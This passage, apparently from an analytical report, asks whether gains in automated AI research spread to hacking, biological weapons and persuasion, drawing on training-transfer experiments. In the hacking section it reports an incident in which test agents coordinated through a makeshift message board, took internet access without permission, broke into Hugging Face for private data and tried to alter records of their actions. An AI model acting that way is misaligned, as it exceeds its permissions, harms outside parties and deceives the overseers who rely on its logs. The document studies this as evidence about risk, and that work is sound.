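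The choice of scale also matters here. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e^ECI, which makes the pass-through constant when the index rises steadily. If capability meant the ECI score itself, each additional point would be a smaller percentage gain, and S would be about −0.04 at a score of 160. Small differences in S can determine whether broad capability accelerates when the loop is only just strong enough. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, as in the earlier example of accelerating efficiency, E is 1.1, and an S of −0.1 is enough to stop broad capability from accelerating.

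Another reason not to rely on the past trend is that it comes from years when companies were also collecting more data and building more training tasks for many different skills. If automated research improved algorithms much faster than anyone could collect new data, the trend might not hold.

### Four ways for gains to spread

Gains in AI research could spread to dangerous abilities through several mechanisms, which can succeed or fail separately. One is that AI research and a dangerous activity use the same skills. AI researchers write programs, find errors in them, plan long projects and check results, and so do people who break into computer systems. This mechanism depends on abilities being linked within a single system, but it doesn't need a general factor that covers all of them, because an overlap between two activities is enough.

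Gains can also spread by making training cheaper. Suppose a new algorithm reaches a given level of performance with a tenth of the computation. A company can use it to train a chemistry system for a tenth of the old cost, or a better one for the same cost, even if the AI system that invented the algorithm cannot do chemistry. The algorithm has to work as well on chemistry as it does on code, but no general factor is necessary.

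Gains in AI research aren't guaranteed to spread to other dangerous abilities. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. If he is right, some of the efficiency gains in programming come from better programming problems to train on, which don't help with chemistry. They also cite an earlier, conflicting estimate that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of the data they already have.

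A third possibility is that someone gives automated researchers a new subject, as in Drexler's idea of services that develop other services. The researchers could gather chemistry data, write practice problems, design tests and train a specialised system. This needs no general factor either, but it happens only if someone wants a chemistry system enough to devote computing power to it. Medicine alone gives companies a strong commercial reason to want one.

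Finally, lower running costs let the same budget run more copies of a model with an existing ability. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test and the level, partly because hardware has got cheaper. They expect that once AI research is fully automated, even the present pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

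Running many copies of a model matters most when a single success is enough. If one attempt to break into a system has a 1 per cent chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and 1,000 attempts are almost certain to produce one. But if the system is secure against everything the model knows how to try, a million copies will all fail. More copies therefore raise the chance of success at tasks the model can already sometimes do, but they don't give it new abilities, except that a large group may solve a problem by dividing it up.

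Three of these mechanisms would work even if abilities were entirely uncorrelated, so the argument that gains will spread is considerably stronger than it would be if it depended on general intelligence. But cheaper training and redirected researchers both need something to learn from, and what is available varies a lot between subjects.

### Data, feedback and answers that nobody can check

AI research is unusually convenient for AI systems to learn, because an agent can change a training program, run it, and see whether the result is better. Chan and colleagues add that AI companies have more data on their own work than on any other industry's, and understand it better.

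Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of AI progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly avoided this limit by letting models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. Chan and colleagues think the key question about data is how widely this method can be applied. They think progress in biology may depend more on feedback from the real world, which is slower, noisier and more expensive.

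Slow feedback can limit progress more than a shortage of researchers. Suppose mastering a skill takes 100 rounds of trial and error, and each round depends on the last. This would take less than two hours if each round took a minute, as it might when testing a small program, but nearly two years if each took a week, as in a simple experiment with living cells. A workforce a thousand times larger couldn't make the cells grow faster, though it could run more experiments in each round and might choose them well enough to need fewer rounds.

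Some tasks give no clear answer even after a long wait. For example, no program can check whether a political strategy was wise. Ord thinks performance may level off in these areas.

Each of these obstacles is weaker against a system that learns well from few examples. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an advanced narrow system might discover an algorithm for learning this way while only trying to improve its benchmark scores. The algorithm might, for example, let a model update itself while people use it. A narrow acceleration could then suddenly become a broad one. They also suggest that AI systems doing research might instead be excellent at small, measurable improvements but poor at finding such breakthroughs. We can't judge which is more likely from past trends in efficiency, because a run of small improvements looks much the same whether or not a breakthrough follows.

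Slow feedback doesn't necessarily make the world safer. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to one person at a time. These slow steps hold back defence more than attack. They think the two sides could keep pace more easily in computer security, where both work mostly in software, though they note that human organisations may be slow to install fixes.

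### What happens when a model practises only one thing

If models get better at programming and biology in the same year, one gain may not have caused the other, since developers may have worked on each subject separately. Researchers can check for spillover by training a model on one subject and testing it on others.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with a 14-billion-parameter model and a set of mathematics problems. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They trained other copies with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions. The table gives scores as percentages. Its last column shows the fine-tuned copy that imitated longer reasoning.

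| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Practising mathematics with reinforcement learning improved every other score, even though the model saw no programming or medical problems during the training. Fine-tuning taught the model nearly as much competition mathematics but made it worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 models that other groups had released and found the same pattern. The training method predicted how far the gains spread better than the model's size or design did.

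They suggest that reinforcement learning does less damage to a model's other skills because it trains the model on its own attempts, which keeps it close to how it already behaves. A model trained to copy a teacher changes more and may lose some of those skills.

To compare models, they divide the average percentage gain on other reasoning tests by the average percentage gain in mathematics. The ratio for the model in the table is about 80 per cent, but the gains spread quite unevenly, and almost all of that figure comes from planning. The planning score started so low that it rose by about 500 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for programming and 7 per cent for medical questions. Without the planning test, the ratio would be about 15 per cent.

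In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied how much training on problems with definite answers helps in conversation, which has no definite answers. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained some copies on mathematics, using a simple program to check the answers. They trained others on ordinary chat, using a second model, itself trained on people's preferences, to score the replies.

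| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 |
| Chat | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 |

The conversation score is the percentage of a model's replies that another language model, acting as judge, preferred to those of a reference model, adjusted for length. Training on mathematics raised it a lot, but less than half as much as training on chat did. Training with an answer checker on more questions didn't help, as another model trained this way on 230,000 questions from many subjects scored only 30.3. Keeping the mathematics problems but replacing the checker with the preference model raised the score only to 34.3. Yin and colleagues got most of the improvement only by changing both the prompts and the way they scored replies.

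The programming scores are harder to interpret. Practice on mathematics problems raised them by 24 points, although those problems involved almost no programming. Practice on chat raised them by the same amount, and it raised mathematics scores nearly as much as practice on mathematics did. If the kind of practice hardly matters, practice may mostly bring out abilities the model had already acquired in earlier training. Yin and colleagues also found that 1,000 prompts produced most of the gain on checkable tasks, which fits this explanation.

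The trained models did solve more competition problems even when every model had up to 32 attempts at each one, which suggests that training did more than make a model's first answer as good as its best one. Whether training adds abilities or only brings out existing ones still matters for an intelligence explosion, because an existing ability can be brought out only once. Spillover would have to happen again in each generation to keep broad abilities rising alongside AI research, and these experiments cover one round of training on models that are far from the frontier.

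### How consistent is the transfer?

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests how practice in one subject affects performance in another, using mathematics, programming, database queries and general reasoning. It reports lower bounds on accuracy, which a trained model will very probably reach on new problems, so the figures may understate what the models can do. Nine of the twelve combinations improved on the original model. Mathematics was the best subject to practise, and it raised the bound for general reasoning by 25.9 points. Practice on database queries lowered the bound for mathematics by 4 points.

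Other results conflict with the large gains in programming. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, reports an experiment in which training on mathematics alone improved performance on logic puzzles by 13.35 per cent but made programming 3.23 per cent worse. Combining mathematics with puzzles helped both, while adding programming often did harm. The difference might be due to the models' starting points, since a model that has hardly practised answering questions has a lot to gain from any practice, while one that already programs well has more to lose. Either way, we can't assume that training in one technical subject always improves performance in another.

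Transfer within one kind of work looks more dependable. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a much larger model, already good at programming, on 1,700 programming tasks. It improved on all six outside benchmarks they tried. On one that involves adding features to existing software, its success rate rose from 31.0 to 43.4 per cent. On another, which involves building complete systems that might take an expert up to 400 hours, it went from completing 1 of the 20 tasks to completing 5, even though the training included nothing on that scale.

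The authors work for Surge AI, which sells training data. They ran each benchmark only once, so a result of five tasks out of 20 could easily have been three or seven. However, the combined improvement across the benchmarks is too large to plausibly be chance, and it remains when they count only benchmarks released after they had collected their training tasks.

Mehta and colleagues think the model learned to finish a job properly. Before the extra training, half of its failed attempts on the new-features benchmark passed at least 86 per cent of the tests for the requested feature. Afterwards it was more likely to cover the whole specification, test its own work and avoid breaking things that already worked. They compared only attempts at tasks the model had newly learned to solve, so the comparison was bound to favour the trained model. But the explanation is believable, and these habits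 would be useful in almost any long task. In earlier work, the same group trained a model on office work with no programming tasks, and its success rate on a programming benchmark rose from 20.5 to 26.3 per cent.

None of these experiments limited practice to AI research. Programming is the closest substitute, and the results suggest that practising it would help most with other programming tasks, somewhat with other problems whose answers can be checked, and less with anything that depends on human judgement.

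### Hacking

By that standard, hacking is the dangerous ability most likely to improve along with AI research. Two of the benchmarks on which Mehta and colleagues' model improved mix security tasks with many others. A combined score doesn't show how much of the gain came from the security tasks, but the skills overlap heavily. Feedback is also fast, because a program can check whether an attack on a test system has worked. Cheaper training, redirected researchers and extra copies should therefore all improve hacking.

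An incident in July 2026 shows how advanced these abilities already were. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI was testing the computer security skills of about 1,200 internal agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. The agents set up a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get private information. They also tried to alter the records of their actions.

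This is strong evidence that AI agents can hack real organisations, and some evidence that many copies can use one another's work. It isn't evidence that gains in AI research spread to hacking. For that, we would need to know what the agents had practised and how similar agents would have done without that practice.

Chan and colleagues mention that AI systems could become superhuman in narrow areas such as computer security and mathematics long before they are superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. This is somewhat reassuring about biology or persuasion, but much less so about hacking, which would be one of the first abilities to arrive.

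### Biological weapons

For biology, the experimental results are mixed even on written questions. Training on mathematics raised the graduate-level science score of Huan and colleagues' model by 15 points but did not raise the score of Yin and colleagues' model. This may be because Huan and colleagues' model is more than three times as large, but the two groups also used different training problems and settings. On medical questions, Huan and colleagues' model gained less than 3 points.

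Designing a weapon also involves more than answering questions, and making one requires practical skill. This skill is a good example of what Ord says training data lack, since people learn much of a laboratory technique by watching and trying, and often can't put what they learn into words. An AI system that got better at AI research wouldn't acquire this knowledge by writing more programs, and copies of the system would lack it too.

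So the more plausible danger comes from cheaper training and from researchers, human or automated, who decide to work on biology. They would probably have good reasons, such as designing vaccines, but the knowledge that helps with that can overlap with the knowledge that helps to design a virus. Slow experiments would limit how fast an AI system could improve at biology, though less so if enough useful data already existed for it to learn from first. Chan and colleagues also worry about the order of events, such as models becoming capable in biology before developers have good enough safeguards against misuse.

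### Persuasion

The conversation scores are the closest thing to a measure of persuasion in these experiments, but they are a rough one, because a judge can prefer a reply without changing their mind. Yin and colleagues' results suggest that practice on checkable problems improves this kind of ability up to a point, and that further improvement requires feedback based on what people like.

That feedback can come quickly. A company with millions of users could find out within a day which of two messages more people act on, and train on the results. Missing data may therefore be less of an obstacle for mass persuasion than for biology, and progress would depend mostly on whether someone chose to train for it. More copies of an already persuasive system would also clearly help, because they could talk to many people at once.

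Chan and colleagues worry about another use, in which people with access to advanced AI systems try to persuade a few key decision-makers. A minister or a general offers few chances to practise, and a failed attempt may make the next one harder. Copies of a system would help less here, unless they could rehearse on a good simulation of that person. The system would have to apply what it had learned from other people, and neither mathematics tests nor chat ratings measure that kind of transfer.
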